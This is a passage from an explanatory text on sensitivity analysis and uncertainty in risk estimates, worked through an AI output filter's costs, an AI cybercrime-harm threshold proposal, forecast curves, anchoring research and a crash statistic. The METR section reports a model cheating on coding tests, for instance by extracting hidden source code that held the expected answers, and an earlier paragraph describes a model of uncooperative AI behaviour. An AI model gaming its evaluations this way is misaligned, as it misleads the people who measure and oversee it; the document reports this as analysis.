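The last column uses the company's assumed ranges. Without it, all four inputs would look equally worrying, because readers can interpret a factor of four only by comparing it with how far off each input might be.

EleutherAI, an AI research group, reports values of this kind for its 2026 model of whether people keep control of AI systems that help build their successors. In the central case, uncooperative behaviour settles at about 25% of the AI work. The group treats anything above 10% as high risk, though it admits this threshold is somewhat arbitrary. The share falls just below 10% if cooperative development accidentally produces half as much uncooperative AI as assumed, or if finding and fixing misbehaviour is three to six times as effective. The first change is smaller, but that makes it more likely only if the two inputs are about equally uncertain. The group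 also suggests useful measurements, such as auditing older models with newer tests to learn how much misbehaviour the original audits missed.

The weakness of a single break-even value is that the other inputs are still assumptions. Showing how it moves with two of them takes only a small table. With e at 80% and f at 1%, the filter breaks even at these values of p, in requests per million:

| Harm from one answer | Wrong block costs $0.50 | Wrong block costs $2 | Wrong block costs $8 |
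|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 6.3 | 25 | 100 |
| $10,000 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 10 |
| $100,000 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 1 |

If a harmful answer does $100,000 of damage, the filter is worth its cost across the company's whole range for p, from 1 to 100 per million. If a harmful answer does $1,000 of damage and a wrong block costs $8, the filter is worth its cost only if p is at least 100 per million. People who can't agree on p may still agree on which row of the table applies.

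### What better information is worth

Once the company knows which inputs are uncertain, it must decide whether to spend money measuring them. The value of information is how much a measurement would improve the decision, on average. If no possible finding would change the decision, the measurement has no value for that decision, however uncertain the input is.

With its present ranges, a company that goes by expected value would install the filter, since the expected net benefit is about $522,000 per million requests. Suppose it could first learn the true value of every input. This would change the decision only if the filter turned out to cost more than it saves. The chance of that is 28%, and the average loss in such cases is about $65,000, so the information is worth

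0.28 × $65,000 ≈ $18,000 per million requests

In a simulation, the analyst records the loss in every draw where the filter loses money, records zero in the others, and takes the average. The $18,000 is the most any study of these inputs could be worth for this decision.

The calculation for a single input is similar. For each possible value of p, the analyst averages the net benefit over the other inputs and checks whether the company would still install the filter. It would not if p were below about 2.2 per million. This threshold is slightly lower than the break-even value of 2.5 per million because it uses the means of the other inputs instead of their central values.

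| What the company learns | Value per million requests |
|---|---|
| v | $50 |
| f | $230 |
| p | $2,700 |
| H | $2,700 |
| f and v | $1,700 |
| p and H | $11,000 |
| All four | $18,000 |

The company should therefore study p and H first, preferably together. Learning both is worth about twice as much as the value of learning p alone plus the value of learning H alone, because the filter loses money mostly when both are low. Although f accounted for half as much of the variance in log R as p did, learning f is worth less than a tenth as much as learning p, because an unfavourable f would rarely be enough to change the decision.

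Unfortunately, f is the only input in the table that the company can easily test before release. A $1,000 test would not be worth running for this decision alone at a million requests, but it would be at 100 million, where the information is worth $23,000. The company may also have another reason to run the test, such as choosing the filter's alarm threshold.

These values also depend on the assumed ranges, although some are fairly stable. If p and H have the correlation of −0.7 considered earlier, the expected net benefit falls from $522,000 to about $98,000, but knowing everything is still worth about $17,000.

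### Describing the cases in which a plan fails

The value of information can't be calculated without probabilities, and people may not agree on any. Analysts at RAND developed robust decision making for such situations. They take a proposed plan, run a model of it with thousands of combinations of inputs, and look for the conditions in which the plan fails. In a step called scenario discovery, a computer searches for a short description of the failures, usually limits on two or three inputs. A good description has high *coverage*, meaning it includes most of the failures, and high *density*, meaning most of the cases it includes are failures.

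For the filter, one such description is "fewer than 10 harmful requests per million, each doing less than $10,000 of harm". If the company draws inputs from its own distributions, a quarter of the draws fit this description. The filter loses money in 68% of those draws (the density), and they include 61% of all draws in which it loses money (the coverage). Analysts who don't trust any distribution can instead spread the draws evenly over the ranges, but the percentages are then shares of the runs, not probabilities.

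Kozlova and Yeomans describe a related method, Monte Carlo filtering, which sorts the draws into successes and failures and compares the inputs in the two groups. In the draws where the filter loses, p has a geometric mean of 3.7 per million, compared with 14.7 in the others. v differs much less, at $2.87 in the losing draws and $1.74 in the others.

A description like this is often easier to use than a list of percentages because the company can compare it with a real product. The office assistant mentioned earlier, with 2 harmful requests per million, meets the first condition. If its harmful requests are also mostly minor, the company should probably either not install the filter or use a narrower one that screens only for serious harm.

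### When the form of the model decides

The methods so far vary the inputs but not the formula. The filter's formula assumes that people whose requests are blocked do not get the same answer elsewhere. If 75% of them did, the filter would only break even. Varying p, H, f and v would not reveal this, because the formula does not include the share of people who get the answer elsewhere. An author has to think of that share before adding it as an input.

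METR (2026), which tests the abilities of AI models, found in June 2026 that the choice of scoring rule could matter more than all the statistical uncertainty in its data. It was measuring the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The test consists of over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*). The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon under three scoring rules.

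| How METR treats a cheating attempt | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

Counting cheating as failure makes the estimate too low if the model could have solved the task honestly, and counting it as success makes the estimate too high if the model could not. Excluding the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. The interval of 5 to 40 hours contains neither of the other two estimates because it assumes the first rule and leaves out the uncertainty about which rule to use. A reader who saw only that row would think METR knew much more than it did.

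METR considers none of the three figures robust. It still concluded from the long-term trend and other test scores that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. Using other evidence is sensible when a result depends on an arbitrary choice, though those other scores came from OpenAI, which developed the model.

The shape of a curve can matter just as much. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from 2025 about the arrival of superhuman AI, came with a forecast of when AI would write code better and more cheaply than human researchers. One version of the forecast starts with an AI that can do 15-minute tasks with 80% reliability and assumes that this length first doubles in 4.5 months. The authors gave a probability of about 40% to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for all future doublings is then

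4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + ...) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

On this curve, the AI can do infinitely long tasks after 45 months, whatever task length it starts from. One reader changed the starting length from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely arrival date was still in 2026, with a median of 2035. The model drew many of its inputs from distributions, so it seemed to account for the uncertainty, but it used single values for the starting length and for the 10% by which each doubling time shrinks. If each doubling took 5% less time than the one before instead, the 45 months would become 90.

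A computational physicist who made this point in a long criticism of the model also fitted two curves to the same 11 measurements of past AI models. Each curve had three adjustable values, and they fitted almost equally well. One reached infinity by 2030, while the other predicted AI that could do tasks lasting a few months.

The forecasters acknowledged several mistakes and paid the critic $500. They had already posted a new version that allowed the 10% to vary, which made one forecaster's median date about two years later. They had also said they preferred a second version of the forecast, in which the shape of the curve matters less. The critic replied that this second version contains the same curve and more guesses. The forecasters maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility and challenged others to build a better model.

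Another defender, who had worked in technology forecasting for over a decade, ranked the report among the best 1% of its kind. He argued that such models are useful for exploring how conclusions follow from assumptions, and that people who simply believe the conclusions tend to regret it. This is a good defence of the model as an illustration, but a weaker one of the dates, the part most readers are likely to remember. The criticism shows that the dates on this curve came mainly from the choice of its shape and only slightly from the data. It doesn't show that superhuman coders by 2027 were unlikely, since there could be other reasons to expect them.

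### Varying inputs that have no data

When data are missing, sensitivity analysis can at least show which gaps matter. In *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety*, Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025) modelled an automated car that moves between eight states, defined by whether it is at an intersection, is driving fast and has to brake for a hazard. Records of human driving showed how often cars change state, but there were no suitable data for some other inputs, such as how often a noticed hazard leads to an accident. The researchers varied these inputs within ranges they considered plausible. If an input affected safety noticeably, they looked for a critical upper bound, the break-even value above which accidents would become unacceptably likely.

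The most important input was the failure rate of the driving policy, the software that decides how the car responds to a hazard. When the researchers raised this rate tenfold and kept the car's perception perfect, the chance of an accident in 9,100 hours of driving rose from well below 1% to over 3%. The policy's failure rate after the car had noticed a hazard late hardly mattered, even when they varied it a hundredfold. They concluded that a carmaker can use rough estimates for inputs like this and focus on estimating the others more accurately.

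Popov and colleagues' last set of runs changed several inputs together, and the results fell into two clear groups. They attribute the gap to how often the policy fails when the car has detected the hazard in time. The chance of overlooking a hazard also differed between the groups, so these runs alone don't prove that explanation. But in an earlier set, the car overlooked hazards as often as in the worse group, and its policy failed only after late detection. The chance of an accident in those runs was only about 0.01%, which supports their explanation.

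The finding about late detection also depends on the assumption that the car overlooks at most one hazard in 10,000. At the highest failure rate tested, a hazard noticed late was 100 times as dangerous as one noticed in time but about 10,000 times as rare, so late detection added only about 1% to the accidents. If the car overlooked one hazard in 100, late and timely detection would contribute about equally. Popov and colleagues describe one in 10,000 as probably very optimistic, so the input that "hardly mattered" in those runs could matter a great deal in a real car.

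### What assumed ranges leave untested

Every analysis with assumed ranges has the same problem. Suppose the company says that p is between 5 and 20 per million, instead of between 1 and 100. Then p's share of the variance of log R falls from 35% to 5%, and the tornado chart shows R moving only between 2 and 8. Now p looks unimportant because the company claims to know it well, and the chart doesn't show whether that claim is true.

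Authors may also prefer narrow ranges because honest ones can produce an inconveniently wide result, such as a project that might bring large gains or large losses. Saltelli and colleagues warn that this can tempt modellers to "massage" the inputs. If the company narrowed its ranges by replacing each factor with its square root, so that p could be wrong by a factor of 3.2 instead of 10, the chance of a loss would fall from 28% to 12%. The shares of the four inputs in log R would stay the same, so the sensitivity analysis would not reveal the change. Saltelli and colleagues recommend that when a model informs policy, someone check whether its author has inflated or deflated the uncertainties.

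Sensitivity analysis shows how far a conclusion depends on the inputs within the ranges the author chose, but it doesn't test whether the conclusion is true. That requires evidence from outside the model. If the real p were 0.01 per million, a hundredth of the company's lowest value, the filter would prevent $80 of harm per million requests at a cost of $20,000, and none of these calculations would show this.

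## A published AI estimate taken apart

A published estimate can include a sensitivity analysis and still leave its most important assumption untested. The proposal for AI risk thresholds mentioned earlier is an example. It gave no figure for biological risk but did give figures for cybercrime, and that calculation is short enough to check line by line.

Researchers in the Supervised Program for Alignment Research published the proposal in July 2026. AI companies each decide when a model is dangerous enough to need extra safeguards, and the researchers wanted a common minimum. For cybercrime, they estimated the yearly harm from releasing a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and how that harm depends on who can use the model. They compared the results with $1 billion, a figure in a California AI law. They call their values priors (starting beliefs that evidence should later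 replace) and warn against using them in release decisions without independent validation.

### From $500 billion to a verdict

The calculation starts with $500 billion, an outside estimate of the harm that cybercrime does in a year. The researchers divided this among ten categories of crime at five levels of attacker skill. Each category has a number of attempts a year (N), a share of attempts that succeed (P₀) and an amount of harm per success (H). They then assumed that AI adds a fraction q of extra attempts, which succeed with probability P_AI:

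added harm = q × N × P_AI × H

The estimate assumes 80 million attempts to trick people into giving up their passwords through messages, of which 10% succeed and do $10,000 of harm each, for a total of $80 billion. If AI adds 20% more attempts and 12% of the added attempts succeed, the added harm is $19.2 billion. The added harm across all ten categories is $67.9 billion when the public can use the model.

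The last step multiplies this by an access factor, the share of the harm expected under public access that remains under another form of release. The table uses the factors for a model that only vetted customers can use.

| Attacker skill | Existing harm | Added harm, public access | Access factor, vetted customers | Added harm, vetted customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | $120 billion | $26.4 billion | 0.1% | $26 million |
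| 2 | $140 billion | $23.3 billion | 0.5% | $116 million |
| 3 | $150 billion | $18.0 billion | 0.9% | $162 million |
| 4 | $60 billion | $0.24 billion | 4.5% | $11 million |
| 5 (highest) | $30 billion | $0.01 billion | 9% | $1 million |
| Total | $500 billion | $67.9 billion | | $316 million |

The factors rise with skill because the researchers expect skilled attackers to be better at posing as legitimate customers. The estimate for public access is far above $1 billion, while the estimate for vetted access is below it, at about $0.32 billion.

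### The inputs, by kind

| Input | Value | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cybercrime harm | $500 billion | Transferred from another report, which combines survey data with assumed multipliers |
| Attempts, success rates and harm per success | Chosen so that the ten categories add up to $500 billion | Assumed |
| Extra attempts because of AI | 2% to 20% | Assumed |
| Success rate with AI, two categories at level 3 | 60% | Measured in a test, then transferred |
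| Success rate with AI, other eight categories | 0.1% to 30% | Assumed |
| Access factors, vetted customers | 0.1% to 9% | Assumed |

The 60% is the only input that comes from testing an AI model. The UK's AI Security Institute had Mythos Preview attempt a long attack on a simulated network, and the model completed it in 6 of 10 runs. The exact 95% confidence interval for that result is 26% to 88%, which would put the public-access total between $58 billion and $76 billion. This range accounts only for chance variation across ten runs, not for the difference between a simulated network and a real company, or for the amount of computing the model may use, which also affects how often it succeeds.

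The $500 billion figure comes from *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a report from the research organisation GovAI. It is the sum of about $200 billion in losses to individuals, $200 billion in losses and repair costs for businesses, and $100 billion in spending on defence.

The business part begins with a UK government survey of 2,180 businesses, of which 43% had experienced a breach or attack in the past year. Of those, 16% had suffered harm as a result, and the worst incident had cost each harmed business £8,260 on average. That averages $726 per business surveyed. Lukosiute and colleagues then multiplied by 3 to include the year's other incidents, by 1.4 million businesses, by 1.8 to include the public sector, and by 32 to scale from the UK to the world. The product is $176 billion, which they rounded to $200 billion.

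The paper describes its multiplier of 3 as a subjective assumption. If the worst incident were the only cost, the business part of the estimate would be about $59 billion. If all of the roughly 20 attacks in a year were as bad as the worst one, it would be about $1.2 trillion. The paper gives both figures and suggests the truth is closer to the first. This seems reasonable, but the survey didn't ask for the total cost, so it can't confirm the multiplier.

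The estimate for individuals scales up a US survey of six types of crime by dividing by those types' share of all cybercrime. The report's table of inputs lists this share as 14%, but the formula in the same table uses 30%. Using 14% instead of 30% raises losses to individuals from about $207 billion to about $444 billion, and the total from $500 billion to nearly $750 billion.

Lukosiute and colleagues give a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion for the total, which easily includes both figures. The interval is best read as their judgement of how far off their total might be, because they don't calculate it from the uncertainty in each input.

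### Fitting categories backwards to a total

The ten categories add up to exactly $500 billion because the researchers chose the values to produce that total. They acknowledge this and say that a mature version should estimate each category from its own data, such as insurance claims and records of ransom payments. Until then, the match between the categories and the total is not evidence that either is correct.

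Backward fitting also makes the model look more detailed than it is. If B is a category's existing harm, then B = N × P₀ × H, and the formula for added harm becomes

added harm = B × q × (P_AI / P₀)

The number of attempts and the harm per success no longer affect the result individually. The researchers could have assumed 8 million password thefts at $100,000 each instead of 80 million at $10,000, and the result would still be $19.2 billion.

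The way the researchers divide up the $500 billion affects the result. Each dollar of existing harm from password theft produces 24 cents of added harm, while a dollar at the top two skill levels produces at most half a cent. Moving $50 billion from password theft to the top levels would therefore lower the public-access total by about $12 billion. As the researchers acknowledge, their own allocation produces the finding that low-skill crime causes most of the added harm.

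The fit also treats the whole $500 billion as harm from successful attacks, although $100 billion of it is spending on defence. Leaving out this spending would lower every result by a fifth, which is small compared with the other uncertainties.

### What the sensitivity table tests

The researchers recalculated the added harm, in billions of dollars a year, using each end of the outside estimate's 90% interval.

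| Who can use the model | Existing harm $100 billion | $500 billion | $1,000 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, by downloading it | 27.2 | 135.8 | 271.6 |
| The public, through the company | 13.6 | 67.9 | 135.8 |
| The public, with safety filters | 7.9 | 39.3 | 78.7 |
| Vetted customers | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| The company's own staff | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |

Every result in the table is proportional to the $500 billion, so the left column is the middle one divided by five and the right column is the middle one doubled. The access factors and the assumed increases due to AI are the same throughout. No row crosses $1 billion, which makes the verdict on vetted access appear as firm as the verdict on public access. The researchers cite the table to support their claim that their structural conclusions are robust to reasonable variation in the priors, but it varies only one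 prior.

Elsewhere they say that the access factors determine the release verdict, and those factors have no source. If all of them were about 3.2 times larger, which would be a small error for values nobody has measured, vetted access would reach $1 billion. If existing harm were $1 trillion, making them 1.6 times larger would be enough.

Alternatively, only one factor might be wrong. The next table gives the value each factor would need, with the others unchanged, for the vetted-access estimate to reach $1 billion.

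| Attacker skill | Assumed factor | Break-even value, existing harm $500 billion | Break-even value, existing harm $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.8% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 3.4% | 1.3% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 4.7% | 1.9% |

All of these percentages are low, so the verdict holds only if vetting almost never fails. The formula behind the factors includes a term for leakage, meaning access that bypasses the controls. One extra percentage point of leakage at every skill level would add $0.68 billion and bring the total to almost exactly $1 billion.

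The allocation among categories matters much less here. Even if all $500 billion of existing harm were at level 3, where vetted access adds the most harm per dollar of existing harm, it would add only $0.54 billion. The assumed increases due to AI matter as much as the access factors, because the two are multiplied together. The researchers warn that one person with a fully autonomous system might launch far more attacks than their model allows. If there were 3.2 times as many extra attempts in every category, the harm added by vetted access would again reach $1 billion.

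The assumed harm from the most skilled attacks is another weak point. The model puts it at $0.25 billion a year for levels 4 and 5 together, and the researchers say that setting it to zero would not change the headline result. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, also from July 2026, concluded that worms that destroy data would alone plausibly add billions of dollars a year in damage if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to develop elite exploits. An extra $5 billion at level 4 would hardly change the public-access total, but it would raise the vetted-access figure from $0.32 billion to $0.54 billion, because the model assumes vetting is less effective against skilled attackers.

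### Carrying the uncertainty through

The researchers used single values throughout. The method they follow requires a range for each input and a Monte Carlo simulation, but they left both for later work.

A rough version needs only the logarithms used earlier for the filter. Suppose existing harm follows a lognormal distribution with the published 90% interval. Suppose also that the assumed increases share an error with a 90% range of a factor of ten in either direction, and that the access factors share a separate error of the same size. Both factor-of-ten ranges are invented, and the three sources of error are assumed to be independent.

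Under these assumptions, public access has about a 99% chance of adding more than $1 billion a year in harm, and vetted access has about a 22% chance. The sensitivity table doesn't show that the risk from vetted access is this large, because its entry for vetted access is "no" at every level of existing harm.

### Two values for one probability

The proposal estimates the success rate at level 3 in two ways. The researchers used the test result of 0.60, and they also split an attack into phases and multiplied the chances of success in each. They took the chances for each phase from the small-company ransomware scenario in SaferAI's study of cyberattacks. The product is 0.084, about a seventh of the test result.

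The researchers acknowledge the conflict and call it an open modelling question. They also varied the two phases that seemed hardest for AI models in the simulated network, but the product stayed between about 0.05 and 0.12, so those two phases can't explain the gap. One possible explanation is that the borrowed values describe a different kind of attack.

Only the 0.60 enters the total. If 0.084 replaced it, the added harm at level 3 would fall from $18 billion to $2.5 billion, and the public-access total would fall from $67.9 billion to about $52 billion, still far above $1 billion. The vetted-access total would fall to about $0.18 billion, and the access factors would have to be 5.7 times as large to change the conclusion.

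However, replacing only that number creates a new problem. The model assumes that 50% of level 3 attacks succeed without AI, so a value of 0.084 would mean that attempts made with AI succeed far less often. If the 50% is too high by the same factor, correcting both numbers leaves the ratio P_AI / P₀ unchanged, and the total would remain $67.9 billion with existing harm still fitted to $500 billion.

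### Defensive uses of AI

The same models that help attackers can help companies find and fix weaknesses. The $67.9 billion estimate excludes this benefit, so it is a gross figure. To test how much the exclusion matters, the researchers assumed that defensive AI prevents some of the added harm at levels 1 and 2, where they judge it to be most mature.

| Share of added harm prevented at levels 1 and 2 | Public-access total |
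|---|---|
| 0% | $67.9 billion |
| 25% | $55.5 billion |
| 50% | $43.1 billion |
| 75% | $30.7 billion |
| 100% | $18.25 billion |

They conclude that the harm from public access stays above $1 billion even if defenders cancel all the added harm from low-skill crime. This is true for the harm that AI adds, but better defences would also stop attacks that criminals already make without AI. Existing harm is $500 billion in the model, so a 14% reduction in it would offset the entire $67.9 billion of added harm. The test can't show a net benefit because defenders in it can reduce only the added harm. Lukosiute and colleagues think the net effect of AI on cybercrime could be positive, and the proposal's calculation doesn't rule that out.

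The model also leaves out a possible increase in harm, because it applies the higher success rates only to extra attempts and assumes that existing attackers do no better than before. If existing attackers also used AI and reached the same rates at levels 1 to 3, the harm would rise by a further $96.5 billion. Correcting either omission would change the estimate by more than the headline figure, but in opposite directions.

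### How much the public-access result means

The result for public access is very robust as a claim about gross harm. It would fall below $1 billion only if the assumed increases were 68 times too high, or if the $500 billion were reallocated so that less than about $8 billion remained at levels 1 to 3.

But it is robust mostly because $1 billion is tiny compared with $500 billion. Lukosiute and colleagues calculate that a 0.2% increase in cybercrime would add $1 billion. They also find the data on cybercrime too poor to reveal gradual increases caused by AI, so an increase of that size could go unconfirmed. A forum post, *Is cybercrime really costing trillions per year*, raises a similar objection to a limit of $10 billion a year. If cybercrime costs over a trillion dollars, anything that makes attackers 1% more productive exceeds the limit, which raises the question of whether useful improvements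 to ordinary software would have to be banned.

The proposal's figures support this objection. A model that never completed the simulated attack would still add $49.9 billion a year under public access, because nearly three quarters of the $67.9 billion comes from levels 1 and 2, where the estimate doesn't use the test result. Comparing the total with $1 billion therefore can't distinguish a model with advanced hacking abilities from one without them.

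The $1 billion threshold is also a poor match for the model's total, because the Californian law applies it to a single incident, while the model adds up millions of small crimes over a year. The researchers acknowledge this and use it only as a rough point of reference. Some companies' safety frameworks have referred to harm of $100 billion or more. Public access would stay under a $100 billion threshold at $67.9 billion, but would exceed it if existing harm were above about $740 billion, a figure well inside the published interval.

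### Claims that survive the assumptions

The researchers make strong claims only about public access and describe the result for vetted access as sensitive to the values they assumed. Their proposed threshold does not depend on the dollar figures. It would require a company to add safeguards once its model had completed the whole simulated attack, which no model released before 2026 had done.

One lucky run is enough to trigger the rule, although the researchers tried to prevent this by requiring the lower end of an exact confidence interval for the completion rate to be above zero. The lower end of such an interval is above zero whenever at least one run succeeds. A model that completes the attack 5% of the time would therefore trigger the rule in 40% of evaluations with ten runs and in over 99% of evaluations with a hundred.

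The most useful thing they do with the dollar figures is to turn them around. Instead of only asserting that vetted access is safe enough, they calculate how good the vetting would have to be:

$1 billion / $67.9 billion ≈ 1.5%

To stay below $1 billion, a company has to reduce exposure to at most about 1.5% of what it would be under public access. An auditor can look for evidence that a company meets this break-even target, but the target depends on the assumed inputs. It would be 7.4% if existing harm were $100 billion and 0.7% if it were $1 trillion. The target is also an average weighted by harm, so an auditor would need separate results for each level of attacker. For example, if vetting kept out everyone at levels 1 and 2, the company could still meet the target with up to about 5.5% of the exposure at level 3 remaining.

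For each main input, the researchers list the evidence that should replace it and who might supply it. Replacing the access factors, for instance, requires data on how often identity checks accept false customers, how often people get past a model's refusals, and how often someone takes over a customer's account. Some of these figures may not be public.

The researchers did not give a number for biological risk because they would have to multiply three quantities that cannot be observed: how often people attempt sophisticated biological attacks, how often those attacks succeed, and how much harm follows. Such attacks have been too rare to leave a usable record. Later data on losses may help correct a wrong estimate of cybercrime, but there would be no such data to check a biological estimate. The researchers therefore give the structure of the calculation without assigning values to the number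 of attacks or the harm from each, and say which expert estimates someone would have to collect first.

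## How assumed values come to be read as measurements, and how to report them

The cybercrime estimate came with a warning not to base release decisions on its values. Such warnings are easily lost because each person who repeats a value leaves out a little of what the last one knew. Readers can then mistake an assumed value for a measurement, even though no one lied.

### From guess to fact

Suppose an analyst at the filter company writes in a spreadsheet that 10 requests per million would lead to harm, and marks the value as illustrative. The spreadsheet displays the resulting ratio as 4.00, and she copies that into her summary. Writing 4.00 implies the true ratio lies between 3.995 and 4.005, but the company's own 90% range runs from 0.08 to 195. This is false precision, which means stating a number more exactly than the evidence allows.

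To keep the summary to one page, she moves the table of inputs to an appendix, which also removes the word "illustrative" from the summary. A manager who has read the summary but not the appendix then puts the 4.00 on a slide, unaware that he is leaving that word out.

Next, another team takes the filter's figure from the slide, which it can cite as a source, although the analyst had none. The cybercrime estimate went through a similar step. Lukosiute and colleagues chose a multiplier of 3 by judgement, and said so. Their $500 billion total depends on that multiplier, the proposal's $67.9 billion depends on the $500 billion, and the proposal's 1.5% target for vetting customers depends on the $67.9 billion. A company that adopted the target would be relying on the multiplier, probably without having heard of it.

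The second team may also build a large simulation of the filter. With a million draws, it would estimate the chance of a loss at 27.9%, to within 0.1 percentage points. That margin covers only the randomness of the draws. The extra draws add no information about p, but a reader can easily assume that the inputs were chosen as carefully as the software was built.

### What people infer from exact numbers

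Extra digits matter because people treat them as information about the speaker. Zhang and Schwarz (2013) attribute this to a norm of conversation. Listeners expect a cooperative speaker to give only as much detail as the speaker can support, so they rely more on a detailed figure. The effect disappears when listeners have reason to doubt the speaker's expertise or honesty.

Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer (2014) ran two related experiments. In the first, 187 undergraduates read answers to numerical questions and rated people who gave answers like "2,611 miles" as more confident than people who gave answers like "2,600 miles", according to InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence*. In the second, 163 paid participants guessed product prices using suggestions from audience members, some round ($60) and some not ($63). When they chose advisers from the audience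 for later rounds, they preferred people who had given more exact suggestions. These results measure perceived confidence, not expertise, as the Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* notes. An analyst who copies 4.00 from a spreadsheet may therefore seem surer than she is.

A larger experiment found the opposite for health risks. In *Risk Estimates From an Online Risk Calculator Are More Believable*, Witteman, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2011) had 3,422 US adults use a mock calculator for the lifetime risk of kidney cancer. Each person received a result close to 2%, shown with zero to three decimal places. Participants found the whole number slightly more believable, and 7% to 10% more of them rated it highly believable. The odds of recalling the figure to within half its value were 30% to 39% lower when it had decimals.

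These results are probably compatible. A distance or a price has an exact value that somebody could know, whereas few people expect a website to calculate their cancer risk to a thousandth of a percent. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* describes a similar idea, the congruence principle, which holds that an estimate should be only as precise as the uncertainty of the outcome permits. A communicator who gives an exact prediction of something nobody can calculate loses credibility. Most readers of a safety estimate can't tell which kind of quantity it is, so they may mistake "dollars of harm prevented" for an amount that someone could count.

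### Starting from someone else's number

A number can also influence people who know that it is a guess. Psychologists call this anchoring, the tendency for estimates to end up near a number the person has just seen. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman described spinning a wheel of fortune in front of people, asking whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asking them to estimate the percentage. *Are quality assessments in science affected by anchoring effects?* reports that the median estimate was 25 for people who saw 10 and 45 for people who saw 65.

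Later work supports the anchoring effect on factual questions. In the Many Labs replication project, about 5,000 people estimated four quantities, such as the population of Chicago, after reading a true but very loose upper or lower limit. *Is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias* reanalyzed the raw data and found that the limits clearly moved the estimates, but by less than in the original 1995 study.

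The evidence for anchoring is much weaker when people are setting prices and know that the number is arbitrary. In *On the effect of anchoring on valuations* (Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof, 2020), 316 participants rolled a ten-sided die twice to produce a price between €0 and €9.90. They said whether they would sell a bottle of wine at that price, then gave the lowest price they would accept. People with high rolls asked for €6.07 on average and people with low rolls €5.79, a difference that chance could easily explain. Each extra euro in the rolled price was associated with an asking price about 2 cents higher (95% interval from 10 cents lower to 14 cents higher).

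Ioannidis and colleagues also reviewed 19 studies and found that anchors changed valuations only when people might have thought the number was informative about the price. Social security numbers seem to be an example, since about a third of the participants in a 1999 experiment said they had found them informative. However, *Is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias* notes that the effect was four times weaker among those participants, which doesn't fit the explanation well.

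Small studies have probably exaggerated the effect of anchors on prices too. In *Underpowered studies and exaggerated effects*, Li, Weigel and colleagues (2025) repeated an experiment in which an anchor had raised bids by 31%, increasing the statistical power (the chance of detecting a real effect) from 46% to 96%. They estimated that the anchor raised bids by 3.4%, with a 95% interval from −3.4% to 10%, according to FORRT's *A field experiment to estimate the effects of anchoring and framing*.

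People will probably treat an assumed value in a published estimate as a clue to the true value, even if the analyst calls it illustrative, because the analyst presumably had some reason for choosing it. This is often sensible. It becomes a problem when a second analyst starts from an assumed 10 per million and adjusts it to 8. A third person then sees two estimates that roughly agree, but the agreement is not evidence because the second estimate came from the first.

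### The 94% of crashes

One statistic about car crashes began as a measurement, but people later assumed it meant something quite different from what had been measured.

*Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (Santokh Singh, 2015), a short brief from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), covers 5,470 crashes from 2005 to 2007, a sample representing about 2.2 million crashes nationwide. For each crash, investigators recorded one "critical reason", the immediate reason for the event that made the crash unavoidable. They assigned it to a driver in 94% of crashes (plus or minus 2.2 percentage points), and to vehicles, the environment and unknown reasons in about 2% each.

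Singh explained that the critical reason is often the last failure in a chain of events, and warned readers not to interpret it as the cause of the crash or as a finding of fault. If a driver takes a bend too fast on an icy road with a missing sign and crashes, investigators can record the driver's decision as the critical reason even though a sign or salt might have prevented the crash.

The US Department of Transportation, of which NHTSA is part, then used the figure to promote automated cars.

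| Document | Claim, paraphrased | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Singh's brief, 2015 | The critical reason lay with a driver in 94% of crashes | |
| *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy*, 2016 | 94% of crashes have a link to a human choice or error | The technical term and the warning are gone |
| *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, 2017 | Human error is the major factor in 94% of fatal crashes | "Crashes" has become "fatal crashes", and the last failure has become the main one |
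| NHTSA's web page on automated vehicles, late 2010s | Human error causes 94% of serious crashes, and automated vehicles could remove it | The figure has become a reason to expect a benefit |

None of these documents states that automated cars will prevent 94% of crashes, but a reader of the last one could easily draw that conclusion, and the figure became a common argument for the cars' safety. The conclusion also assumes that automated cars never make mistakes of their own and that removing the driver's error is enough to prevent the crash. The survey tested neither assumption, because it examined crashes between cars with human drivers.

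In 2020, Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, sorted over 5,000 crashes from the same survey by the kind of mistake the driver had made (*What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?*). In 24% the only mistakes were failures to see or notice something, and in another 10% the driver was incapacitated, for example by alcohol or sleep. They reasoned that automated cars with perfect sensors would prevent these crashes, about a third of the total. The rest might still happen unless designers also programmed the cars to avoid other mistakes, such as driving too fast for the conditions. Planning and decision errors like this contributed to about 40% of the crashes.

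Partners for Automated Vehicle Education, a group that includes companies developing the cars, objected that designers would obviously do so. Reuters reported the group's calculation from the study's figures that 72% of the crashes were avoidable if the cars also obeyed speed limits and other traffic laws.

The same crashes therefore gave estimates of 34%, 72% and 94%, depending on what people assumed about cars not yet built. The 34% is the result of a scenario, so it would be a mistake to treat it as the measured share in place of the 94%, although the assumptions behind it were stated much more clearly. Crash records from automated cars in traffic are better evidence than any of the three.

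### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

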